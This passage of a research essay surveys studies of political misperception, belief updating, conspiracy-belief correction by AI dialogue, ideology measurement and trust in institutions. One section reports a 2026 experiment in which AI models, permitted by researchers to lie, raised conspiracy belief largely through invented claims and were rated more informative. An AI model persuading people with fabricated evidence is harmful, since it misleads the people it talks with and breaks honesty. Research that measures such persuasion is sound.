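Nyhan himself no longer thinks backfire explains why false political beliefs last. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, he observes that such beliefs typically survive for years after fact-checkers have refuted them. He attributes this more to politicians and media that keep repeating the claims and tie them to group identities. If he is right, Ben might believe a correction on Monday and return to his old belief by Friday because the podcast doctor has repeated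 the claim twice.

### Moving in the same direction and staying apart

The political scientist Alexander Coppock argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023) that large differences in how much groups respond to evidence are uncommon, as is backfire. Across many survey experiments, he finds that people of different parties and backgrounds tend to change their views in the direction of the information, by similar and usually small amounts. The groups therefore remain about as far apart as they were.

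One of these experiments revisited the death penalty study by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which each side seemed to grow more confident after reading the same conflicting research. Lord and his co-authors had asked participants how their opinions had changed. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Coppock instead randomly gave people different combinations of studies and compared their opinions afterwards. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty both tended to move towards the conclusions of the studies they read. Guess and Coppock found no backlash on gun control or the minimum wage either. People may therefore be poor judges of how their opinions have changed.

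Some changes in opinion last. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had thousands of people read newspaper op-eds. Republicans and Democrats moved in the same direction, and roughly half of the immediate change remained a month later.

These experiments often present an argument by itself, but partisans outside the laboratory usually know where their leaders stand. In the experiment by Druckman and colleagues that Millar cited against Levy, party endorsements outweighed the strength of the arguments. Partisans may have stopped considering the arguments once they knew their party's position, or they may have considered both and given more weight to the party's position.

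Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) separated these explanations in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. They gave 4,531 American partisans arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues, and told some of them that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded people about as much when they were told the leader disagreed as when they weren't told his position.

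Suppose an argument raises support for a policy by 4 points and the leader's opposition lowers it by 7. People who encounter both end up 3 points less supportive than people who encounter neither. Their support would have been another 4 points lower without the argument, but an observer could easily conclude that the argument had backfired or that people had ignored it. Most of the issues in this experiment concerned what the government should do, however, and people may respond differently to a leader's position on a question of fact.

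For *Consuming cross-cutting media causes learning and moderates attitudes*, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers and offered a randomly chosen 40% of them $15 an hour to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week in September 2020. These viewers were then about 5 percentage points more likely than the rest to believe that people can suffer from long Covid, and about 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. They also became less confident that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad, so some of them had learned about their usual source as well as about the news. These results are evidence against the viewers having belonged to a tightly closed echo chamber, since its members should have dismissed what CNN told them.

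Most of these differences had faded two months later, after the payments ended and the viewers largely returned to their old viewing habits. People who agree to watch CNN for money may also be more open to it than other Fox viewers. Broockman and Kalla's results suggest that many viewers could learn from a rival channel, but that a month of watching it wasn't enough to change their habits or beliefs for long.

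### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test, since many psychologists think people hold on to them because they satisfy a need for certainty, control or belonging. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that previous corrections had failed because they weren't detailed enough or tailored to the individual believer. Believers often know more about their theory than the people arguing with them do, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a standard rebuttal can easily miss the points that persuaded a particular person.

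In one experiment, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. They then had a three-round written conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an AI model that could respond to the evidence they had given. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, reductions of about a fifth. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most people still leaned towards their theory, but with less confidence. When the first experiment's participants answered again after ten days and after two months, the effect had not noticeably shrunk.

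People who trusted AI or institutions more changed their minds more, but Costello and colleagues estimated that belief fell by roughly 7 to 14 points even among those with minimal trust in AI. The effect was also smaller when the theory mattered more to someone's worldview. Among people who gave it the highest importance, belief fell by about 6 points, with a margin of error from almost 0 to 11. Their worldview seems to have weakened the effect without preventing it.

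*Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern in 2026. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and his co-authors had applied their participant screening rules inconsistently, and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public data. The corrected dataset that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released that September has 2,044 people in the main analyses and again shows a reduction of about 20% that was still present after two months. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The central finding therefore looks sound, though some of the figures may change.

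Later experiments suggest that the conversation changed minds mainly because of the evidence it contained. *Just the facts* describes eight versions of the conversation, tested on 1,297 people. The effect survived most of the changes but largely disappeared when the model had to persuade people without facts or evidence. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports another experiment, in which it hardly mattered whether people thought they were talking to a human or a machine. PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* describes a review of 56 samples with a similar result: examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than general encouragement to be sceptical.

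The method also works on beliefs strongly tied to group identity. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Nathaniel Rabb and colleagues found that belief in these theories fell among 1,224 people. The method can work on new theories too. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes conversations held within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that such conversations can weaken theories before people become attached to them.

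These findings don't show that people can tell good evidence from bad. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants also rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative than those that argued against them.

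Arguments against a conspiracy theory did better in some respects. They produced more of the very large changes of mind, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for the theory. When the researchers told the models to use only accurate information, the models became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, apparently because much of their persuasiveness had come from invented or false claims. This is roughly what Levy would expect, since people who respond to evidence will also respond to convincing fakes. A model could strengthen Ben's belief in the hidden deaths by inventing a leaked memo, or weaken it by accurately explaining how insurers count deaths.

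### Adapting corrections to the believer

If people with different worldviews really needed different kinds of evidence, corrections should work better when they suit the person receiving them. Müller and Holzinger (2026), in *When Truth Misleads*, developed a theory of this kind and tested it on 45 Austrian university students. They placed each student on a scale of "epistemic phase", based on answers to a survey:

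raw score = [(trust in institutions + acceptance of science) − (suspicion of elites + reliance on alternative knowledge)] ÷ 4

They rescaled these scores to run from 0, for the student most opposed to institutions, to π, for the most supportive. They then borrowed an idea from the physics of waves, which can reinforce or cancel each other. In their model, the effect of a correction should follow the cosine of the distance between the person and the source. The effect is 1 if the two are at the same point, 0 if they are half the range apart, and −1 if they are at opposite ends. An official correction should therefore help people who trust institutions and backfire on people who don't.

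The students judged three claims, about 5G and health, urban trees and air pollution, and vaccines and DNA. One group read an ordinary fact-check. A second group read an adapted version that described how different communities, such as physicists, doctors and critics of official medicine, see the claim. This group also answered questions about where these views agree and conflict. A control group wrote their own reasons for and against the claim. Müller and Holzinger counted any movement away from the correct answer as backfire. By this measure, 39.3% of answers backfired after the ordinary fact-check, 13.6% after the adapted version and 25.9% in the control group.

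This measure is imprecise. In the control group, a quarter of the answers moved the wrong way although nobody had tried to correct them, probably in part because people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. The differences between the three groups' average changes were not statistically significant. The theory is mainly about people who oppose institutions, but only five students did, and one or two per condition are too few to estimate an effect on them.

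The results were also the reverse of what the theory's cosine formula implies. The fact-check had no average effect on students who opposed institutions, but those who trusted institutions moved 0.79 points away from the answer the researchers counted as correct. Müller and Holzinger suggest that trusting students already knew the answer, and that reading about the false claim again made it more familiar. This might be true, but it isn't the explanation they set out to test.

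A more basic problem is that the paper disagrees with itself about the vaccine claim. The analysis treats it as true, so that a student who came to believe it less counts as moving away from the truth. The appendix, however, gives the claim as "Vaccines alter the human genetic material", which is false, and the fact-check told students so. If the students saw that wording, many of those recorded as backfiring had simply accepted the correction. Reversing the scores for this one claim changes the order of the three groups:

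| Average movement towards the truth, on a scale of 0 to 10 | Fact-check | Adapted version | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −0.39 | 0.00 | −0.14 |
| With the vaccine claim scored as false | +0.57 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

The claim that urban trees "significantly reduce" local air pollution raises a similar difficulty. The analysis scores it as true, but according to the fact-check, the effect is small and trees can make the air worse in narrow streets. A student who lowered her rating from 8 to 6 after reading this had understood it well, yet her answer counts as backfire. The poor result among students who trusted institutions may therefore mean only that they believed what they read.

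A far larger experiment also gives little reason to prefer adapted arguments. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed there had been fraud in the 2020 election. In one version the model tailored its information to the person's claims, and in another it also appealed to their values. Both versions reduced belief in fraud, with no significant difference between them. The strongest believers changed most, though their belief also had the most room to decrease. Adapting an argument may still help when it means answering the evidence a particular person finds convincing, as the model did, but this doesn't require a different standard of evidence for each worldview.

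### Shared standards and unequal starting points

Bayes' rule predicts parallel movement for people who differ only in their starting credences. Suppose Ben's credence in the hidden deaths is 0.80 and his sister's is 0.40. They read the insurers' figures and agree that such figures would be half as likely if the agency were hiding deaths as if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so Ben's odds fall from 4 to 2 and his credence to 0.67. His sister's odds fall from 0.67 to 0.33 and her credence to 0.25. He moves 13 points and she moves 15, so they are still about 40 points apart. If Ben had a basic rule that excluded such figures, his ratio would be 1 and he would have stayed at 0.80.

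Even when groups' average beliefs move in parallel, some members may be using different rules. If belief in a claim fell by 15 points for nine people in ten and rose by 10 for the tenth, the average would still fall by 12.5, and a small community with unusual standards could go unnoticed. Most of these experiments also used ordinary evidence, such as statistics and official reports, so we can learn little from them about someone who treats a spiritual experience as proof.

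Ben and his sister should also eventually agree. After five more independent reports of the same strength, his credence would be about 0.06 and hers about 0.01. Outside experiments, opposed groups often keep disagreeing for decades, but they seldom get the same reports. Participants in these studies volunteered, usually for pay, and had to read what the researchers gave them. Ben could turn off the news or never hear about the insurers. He might also forget their figures or hear a rebuttal on the next podcast, much as the Fox viewers went back to their usual channel.

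These limits matter more for how much good a correction would do in ordinary life than for whether people with opposed worldviews share basic standards. When researchers get such people to look at the same evidence, most groups change their beliefs in the same direction, as we should expect if they share those standards but start from different beliefs.

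## Measuring political stance and general outlook

If people share standards of evidence but start from different beliefs, predicting how Ben will react to a new claim requires measuring his outlook before he hears it. Rabb suggested measuring political stance, underlying ideology and trust in particular figures. Other researchers have measured the first two for decades. Some of their methods work only if a person's beliefs are connected, as the word "worldview" suggests, and many people's beliefs may not be.

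### Asking people where they stand

The quickest way to measure political stance is to ask people to place themselves on a scale. American surveys often use a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and European surveys use one from left to right. The answers are comparable only if respondents mean the same thing by these labels.

Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, surveyed 3,828 Americans. They asked most of them whether each of four textbook beliefs, such as the belief that free markets solve problems better than governments do, defined a liberal, a conservative or neither. On average, people got 1.94 of the four right. Those who called themselves moderate averaged 1.30, so some of them may have chosen that label because they weren't sure what "liberal" and "conservative" meant.

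Yeung and Quek also gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the scale. One version replaced the labels "liberal" and "conservative" with definitions, putting a strong government role in economic and social matters at one end and traditional values and as little government intervention as possible at the other. The correlation between people's positions and their party was 0.58 on the standard scale, 0.56 when the definitions were added to the labels, and 0.26 when the definitions replaced them. Many people seem to use "liberal" and "conservative" partly to say which side they are on. But the unlabelled version may also have confused people. A Republican who wants the government to ban abortion and leave businesses alone will both agree and disagree with the definition at the traditional-values end, and this confusion may account for some of the drop.

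*Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?* (Bauer, Barberá and colleagues, 2017) uses a survey of 3,469 people in Germany, who placed themselves on a ten-point left-right scale and then said what "left" and "right" brought to mind. For each word, about a quarter could name nothing. People who associated "left" with values such as equality placed themselves at 4.06 on average, while those who associated it with political parties placed themselves at 5.38. A difference remained after the researchers accounted for party preference, but people who already lean left may be more likely to think of the left's ideals.

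In national surveys, up to half of Black Americans call themselves conservative, though most vote for Democrats. Stanford FSI's *‘Black Conservatism’ and Familiarity with Ideological Concepts* describes research by the political scientist Hakeem Jefferson, who found that Black Americans who know what "liberal" and "conservative" mean overwhelmingly identify as liberal Democrats. A study that used how people label themselves to predict who believes a false story would group many of those who don't know the terms with white conservatives whose politics they don't share.

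### Working out a position from many answers

Researchers can instead ask about a range of policies and infer each person's position. The usual tool is an ideal-point model, which assumes that a single number, θ, lies behind all of a person's answers. The probability that person i agrees with statement j is

probability of agreeing = logistic(β_j·θ_i − α_j)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), a function that turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into 0.5. The number β is the statement's discrimination, or how sharply it divides people at different positions. The higher α is, the fewer people agree. If α is 0 and β is 1.5, someone at θ = −1 agrees with probability 0.18 and someone at θ = +1 with probability 0.82. If β were 0, both would be equally likely to agree, and their answers would reveal nothing about their positions.

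In practice a computer estimates all these numbers together from thousands of people's answers. Suppose it has already done so for three statements, each with a β of 1.5, and that a higher θ means a stronger wish for the government to leave companies alone:

| Statement | α | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on large companies should not rise | −1.5 | Agrees | Disagrees |
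| Companies should face fewer regulations | 0 | Agrees | Agrees |
| The government should stop inspecting food factories | 1.5 | Disagrees | Agrees |

The probability of the first respondent's three answers is 0.09 if she is at −1, 0.33 if she is at 0 and 0.39 if she is at +1. It peaks at 0.42 if she is at about 0.6, so that is the model's estimate of her position. The second respondent gets the same estimate because, when every β is the same, the estimate depends only on the number of agreements. But his combination of answers is 20 times less probable at that position than hers. A researcher who looks only at the scores will think the two have the same politics.

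In *Moderates* (2023), Fowler, Hill and colleagues tried to identify people like the second respondent among 285,485 Americans who had each answered at least 20 policy questions. Using a statistical model, they estimated that 72.8% gave answers best explained by a position on a single line from liberal to conservative, 20.7% by a separate pattern of opinions and 6.5% by random choice. They concluded that many people who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers really do hold moderate views.

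Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *"Moderates"*, replied that the comparison was unfair. The model lets people who fit the left-right line fall anywhere along it, but it gives everyone with unusual opinions the same pattern. If one group is liberal on economic questions and conservative on social ones, and another is the reverse, the model can treat only one of them as unusual, so it is likely to label the other moderate. In simulations, Broockman and Lauderdale found that the model greatly overstated how many people fit the line. Fowler and colleagues had found fewer people with unusual opinions when they allowed for two dimensions. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, also question whether one left-right scale is enough.

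If Ben wants much tighter control of drug companies and also opposes compulsory vaccination, a single score may put him near the middle, alongside people who have no strong opinion about either. Both of his opinions are relevant to the story of the hidden deaths, but the averaged score doesn't show them.

### Votes, accounts followed and written text

Political scientists first used ideal-point models on the recorded votes of legislators. Barberá (2015), in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together*, applied the idea to the politicians and media accounts that people followed on Twitter. His model assumes that people prefer to follow accounts close to their own position:

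probability of following = logistic(account's popularity + user's interest in politics − γ × distance²)

The number γ sets how much distance matters. If γ is 1, and popularity and interest add up to 0.5, a user follows an account at her own position with probability 0.62 and an account two units away with probability 0.03.

Barberá's estimated positions for members of Congress correlated at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate with positions based on their votes. Knowing only each member's party would give correlations fairly close to these. Within the parties, the correlations were 0.55 for Republicans and 0.61 for Democrats. The method also worked less well in Europe, where it placed some parties at the extremes closer to the center than experts do. Barberá suggests that European politics may need two dimensions to describe.

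The ordinary users in his American sample were unusually engaged in politics. He started with nearly 33 million accounts and kept the 301,537 whose owners tweeted about the election and followed at least three political accounts. People also follow accounts they dislike, to argue with them or keep an eye on them. If Ben follows his podcast doctor and several of the doctor's allies, his estimated position will partly reflect where he gets his information, so it can't show that his politics led him to those sources.

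Language models can estimate people's political positions from what they write. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Gaël Le Mens and Aina Gallego (2025) asked models to place sentences or tweets on a political dimension and averaged the answers. The best models' estimates correlated above 0.90 with benchmarks from experts, paid coders and recorded votes. The texts came from senators, parties and other political actors, who usually state their positions more clearly than an ordinary person would in a message to a relative.

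A model's own political leanings might distort its judgments. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' votes on real parliamentary motions with the parties' votes and found that leading models were left-leaning or centrist and biased against right-wing conservative parties. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews research in which models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible than right-leaning ones. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models described themselves as centrist, but their answers to individual questions put them on the libertarian left. People's descriptions of their own politics can also differ from their answers on specific issues.

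A biased model can still sort texts accurately, just as a socialist historian can tell a conservative speech from a liberal one. Researchers can check a model's accuracy by testing it on texts whose slant is already known. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) sets up such a test with more than 5,700 news articles labeled left or right. Researchers can also repeat the work with a different model. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter about American polling, used a model to classify people's descriptions of their ideal party and found that many self-described moderates didn't have especially moderate goals. A reader got the same result from another survey with another model. This makes a quirk of one model an unlikely explanation, though both models could share a bias.

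### Scales of general outlook

Some researchers want to measure the attitudes that underlie people's opinions on policy. Kahan's cultural worldview scales, which draw on the anthropologist Mary Douglas's work, have two dimensions. One runs from hierarchy to equality and measures whether people think rank and traditional roles should decide who gets what. The other runs from individualism to community and measures how far people think the common good justifies society interfering with individual choices.

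Two older psychological measures also concern authority and rank. Bob Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism scale measures a combination of obedience to established authorities, attachment to convention and hostility to people whom the authorities condemn. Social dominance orientation, introduced by Felicia Pratto, Jim Sidanius and colleagues in 1994, is a preference for some groups to stand above others. Conspiracy mentality, a more recent idea, is a general readiness to believe that powerful people act in secret, whatever the particular theory.

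| Scale | Sample item | Typical reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country | About 0.8 |
| Individualism | The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives | About 0.8 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn | About 0.9 |
| Social dominance | Some groups of people are simply inferior to other groups | 0.83 in the 1994 studies |
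| Conspiracy mentality | Politicians usually do not tell us the true motives for their decisions | About 0.8 |

Reliability here means how consistently people answer a scale's items. If a scale has k items with an average correlation of r, its reliability is roughly

reliability = k·r ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r]

A scale of five items with an average correlation of 0.45 between them has a reliability of 0.80. Adding more items of the same kind raises the reliability even if the average correlation stays the same. High reliability doesn't show that the scale measures what its name suggests.

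Kahan's scales can separate conservatives who want a traditional social order from those who want the government to leave them alone, a distinction that party affiliation doesn't capture. These attitudes tend to go together in the United States, so the gain may be modest. In his numeracy experiment, Kahan instead combined party affiliation with where people placed themselves on a liberal-conservative scale.

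Scales of authoritarianism and social dominance also identify different people. The psychologist John Duckitt links authoritarianism to seeing the world as dangerous and social dominance to seeing it as a competition. Someone who fears disorder might believe a rumour about rising crime, while someone who cares mainly about rank might believe one that flatters his own group. Authoritarianism has also distinguished between members of the same party. Before the 2016 Republican primaries, Matthew MacWilliams found that it helped predict which Republicans supported Trump.

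He measured it with four questions about children, such as whether respect for elders matters more than independence. Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner had promoted these questions because they don't mention politics. But their reliability is only about 0.6, and Efrén Pérez and Marc Hetherington (2014) found that Black and white Americans interpret them differently, so the two groups' scores aren't comparable. Matthew Luttig (2021) found signs that some people change their answers to fit their politics. If so, the scores are partly an effect of party, although researchers often treat them as a cause.

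Of these measures, conspiracy mentality overlaps least with party affiliation. Roland Imhoff and Martin Bruder found that people who scored higher on it tended to dislike powerful groups, whereas authoritarianism and social dominance usually go with prejudice against weaker ones. Imhoff and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 100,000 people in 26 countries and found that conspiracy mentality was higher at both political extremes, especially on the right, and among supporters of parties out of government. Ben's score might therefore fall if his party won an election, even if nothing else about him changed.

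A high score can also reflect good information. One common questionnaire asks how likely it is that government agencies closely monitor all citizens. Someone who had read the documents Snowden leaked could reasonably give a high rating. Rabb quotes a similar item from another scale, that "a few people will always run things anyway". Many political scientists would agree with that. Rabb objects to researchers who use such scores to call believers irrational.

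### Whether conspiracy beliefs form one outlook

People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others. In 1994 Ted Goertzel found this pattern among 348 residents of New Jersey and suggested that some people have a "monological" belief system, in which each theory serves as evidence for the rest. If he was right, a researcher could learn a lot about how Ben will react to the vaccine story by asking him about the moon landings.

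In *Dead and Alive* (2012), Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton studied belief in conspiracy theories that can't both be true. The more strongly students believed Princess Diana had been murdered, the more strongly they believed she had faked her own death. In a second study, students who thought Osama bin Laden was already dead before the American raid in 2011 were also more inclined to think he was still alive. The belief that officials were hiding something accounted for this link. Many writers took these results to mean that conspiracy believers accept contradictions.

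A positive correlation doesn't require even one such person. Imagine that 100 people rate the two Diana theories from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true):

| | People | She was murdered | She faked her death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the official account | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Believe the murder theory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Believe the faked-death theory | 10 | 2 | 6 |

None of these 100 people believes both theories, but the correlation between the two ratings is +0.29 because 80 of them firmly reject both. Among the other 20, the correlation is −1.

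In *Just Dead, Not Alive* (2023), Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues found much the same thing in real data. They gave 7,641 adults 28 sets of contradictory theories. The correlation was positive every time, but mostly because of people who believed the official accounts. Among people who didn't, it was inconsistent and sometimes negative, and it was negative overall when the researchers combined the studies.

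A person can also be somewhat open to two incompatible theories without contradicting himself. A detective can give each of two suspects a 30% chance of having acted alone. If Ben thinks the agency is hiding something but isn't sure what, he may give several rival stories more credence than Ana does. He is consistent as long as his credences in those stories add up to no more than 1.

Goertzel's broader finding, that belief in one conspiracy theory predicts belief in others, still holds. But the connection may reflect something narrower than a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. People who believe a political party is behind a conspiracy are mostly its opponents. In a survey of 500 African Americans, more than half believed that someone was withholding information about AIDS from the public. Researchers have traced such beliefs partly to discrimination and to the Tuskegee study,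 in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Someone who deeply distrusts health officials because of that history may have no interest in theories that the moon landings were faked.

### How loosely most opinions are connected

All these methods are meant to find an outlook that connects a person's opinions. In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) argued that most Americans didn't have one, at least in politics. He called the ties between opinions "constraint". In the static sense, constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. In the dynamic sense, it is whether changing one opinion would lead the person to change others.

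Converse classed about 2.5% of Americans as ideologues, who actively judged parties by an abstract idea such as liberalism, and another 9% as near-ideologues. The largest group, 42%, talked about which parties helped groups such as farmers or workers. Most of the rest talked about good or bad times, or didn't mention any issue. People's opinions on domestic policy issues had an average correlation with each other of 0.53 among candidates for Congress, but only 0.23 among the public. Over three interviews between 1956 and 1960, answers about whether to leave housing and electric power to private business changed as though most people were picking at random.

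According to Converse, constraint comes less from logic than from what people learn from each other. A few creative people combine ideas into a package, and others learn "what goes with what", often without learning why. He expected that most Americans knew communists were atheists but that few could explain the connection. The combinations can surprise outsiders, as when someone who knows the Amish learns that the Shakers, another religious community that withdrew from the world, loved labour-saving inventions and built an early washing machine.

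Later researchers have challenged his gloomier conclusions. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) argued that much of the apparent randomness came from relying on single, imprecise survey questions, because people's average positions over many questions were far more stable. This is evidence that the public has opinions, but not that those opinions are tightly connected. By the formula for reliability, 20 questions with an average correlation of only 0.23 make a scale with a reliability of 0.86. A researcher can therefore place people dependably on such a scale without knowing what most of them think about any particular issue.

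Low correlations between opinions across the public can also hide connections that make sense to an individual. Converse noted that Americans who wanted more welfare services were, if anything, keener on cutting taxes. Someone who thinks officials waste half of what they collect could consistently want both. An interviewer would have to ask for the person's reasons to discover such a link.

People may believe the story of the hidden deaths for different reasons. Ben connects it to past scandals, drug companies and the way powerful institutions behave, so his worldview can explain a good deal about his belief. His neighbour may believe it because a friend mentioned it, and have no settled opinion about any of those things, in which case a worldview can explain very little.

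### Drawing beliefs as a network

Belief networks let researchers study connections without assuming that one dimension lies behind them. Each attitude is a node, and a line joins two nodes if they are still related after the researcher allows for all the others. The usual measure of this is the partial correlation. For attitudes x and y, allowing for a third attitude z, it is

partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) ÷ √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

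Suppose that distrust of the agency correlates at 0.60 with both fear of vaccines and opposition to compulsory vaccination, and that fear and opposition correlate at 0.40 with each other. After controlling for distrust, the correlation between fear and opposition nearly disappears, falling to (0.40 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.06. The correlation between distrust and either of the other attitudes, controlling for the remaining one, is 0.49. These partial correlations sum to 0.98 for distrust and 0.55 for each of the others, which makes distrust the most central attitude.

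Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey (2017) mapped American attitudes as a network and found that calling oneself liberal or conservative was at the centre. This might mean that people derive their opinions from an ideological identity. But Yeung and Quek found that the labels carry a good deal of party loyalty, so people's choice of label may partly reflect which party they side with.

A network made from one survey can't show whether Ben's other beliefs would change if he came to trust the agency, even if that attitude is central in the network, because the links describe differences between people. People who exercise a lot tend to have lower heart rates than people who don't, but going for a run raises a person's heart rate. Similarly, people who distrust the agency may also fear vaccines, but a person who loses trust in it this month need not become more afraid. Mark Brandt and Scott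 Morgan (2022) argue that comparisons between people tell us little about the belief system within any one person.

Experiments support this caution. Coppock and Green (2022) changed people's attitudes on one issue and found that related attitudes need not change with them. This was true even of political elites, whose opinions fit together closely in Converse's static sense. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may hold consistent opinions because others are more likely to criticise them for inconsistency. If so, opinions can be consistent without any one of them supporting the rest, and correcting Ben's view of the agency might not change his fear of the vaccine.

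### Scales that contain the belief they explain

A scale can also predict a belief simply because it includes a question about that belief. Suppose a researcher asks about five conspiracy theories, including the story of the hidden deaths, and adds up the answers to get a score for "conspiracy thinking". Even if the five beliefs are unrelated, the score will correlate at about 0.45 with belief in the hidden deaths (1/√5, if the answers to each question vary equally), because that belief makes up a fifth of the score.

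Leaving out the one item solves this problem, but a subtler one remains in Garrett and Weeks's statements about power and truth. Believing in a particular cover-up gives people a reason to agree with general statements about secrecy. Müller and Holzinger's scale has the same weakness because it counts suspicion of elites. Kahan's item about government interference is safer when the belief being studied is about vaccines than when it is about whether regulations work.

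Such scales can still be useful for prediction. A health department can use them to predict where a rumour will spread without knowing which belief came first, but that order matters to anyone who claims that Ben's outlook explains his belief. To test that claim, a researcher would have to measure the outlook before the story appeared, with questions that don't mention officials, medicine or secrecy, and then see whether it predicted belief among people of the same party who had heard the story equally often. Feldman and Stenner's questions about children come close to providing such a measure, since people's opinions about good manners don't follow from what they think of a vaccine.

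## Measuring which people and institutions someone trusts

Two people with the same politics and general outlook can still disagree about the hidden deaths if one of them listens to Ben's podcast doctor and the other has a friend at the agency. Trust in particular figures is the last of Rabb's three dimensions, and it was the only difference between Ana and Ben in the arithmetic of the agency's denial. The simplest way to measure this trust is to ask people about it, but their answers depend a good deal on the question.

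### Asking people whom they trust

General questions about trust leave people to decide whom they are being asked about. In a September 2026 survey of 5,193 American adults, 50% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026). A Republican who thought of Fox News was rating a different organisation from one who thought of CNN.

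Shearer, Eddy and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources*, asked 9,482 adults about 30 news sources by name. Among Democrats, 58% trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it. Among Republicans, 21% trusted it and 58% distrusted it. Fox News was trusted by 56% of Republicans and distrusted by 64% of Democrats. For most of the 30 sources, more Republicans expressed distrust than trust, while more Democrats expressed trust than distrust.

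Even these figures can mislead when few people have heard of a source. Only 14% of Republicans said they trusted the Tucker Carlson Network, fewer than trusted CNN. But only 37% had heard of it, compared with 94% for CNN. Among Republicans who had heard of each source, about 38% trusted Carlson's network and 22% trusted CNN. A researcher can ask Ben directly whether he trusts his podcast doctor more than the agency, but to compare trust in the two across a whole country, the researcher has to allow for the many people who have never heard of the doctor.

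Trust also varies by subject, and when sources disagree, whom a person believes depends on which source they trust more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,650 American adults surveyed in February were confident in vaccine safety information from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. But if the CDC and the American Medical Association disagreed about a vaccine's safety, only 15% would accept the CDC's recommendation, while 34% would accept the association's. The rest were unsure or would accept neither. Many people who are confident in the CDC would therefore not side with it against the association.

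An institution's name also refers to many different people. In the same survey, 67% of respondents were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies, and 43% were confident in the agencies' leaders. Someone who says he distrusts "the agency" might believe a statement from one of its statisticians.

### Three polls about one agency

Three 2026 polls of trust in the CDC produced very different results for the two parties. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation surveyed 2,205 adults in the spring for *One Year In* (2026). KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, published its poll in the summer. Gallup polled 1,000 adults in September and put the CDC question to about 600 of them (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*).

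| | Question about the CDC | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and de Beaumont | Do you trust its health recommendations? | 34% | 67% |
| KFF | Do you have at least a fair amount of trust in it for reliable health information? | 58% | 49% |
| Gallup | Is its performance excellent or good? | 20% | 32% |

In two of these polls Republicans think better of the CDC, and in the third Democrats do. The wording probably explains some of the difference. A Democrat may think the agency's leaders are doing a terrible job, reject their new vaccine recommendations, and still trust its website on food poisoning. The order of the questions may matter too. People in the Harvard poll were asked about the CDC straight after two explicitly political questions. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg centre, told Grabenstein (2026), in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public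 health recommendations*, that this makes polarised answers more likely.

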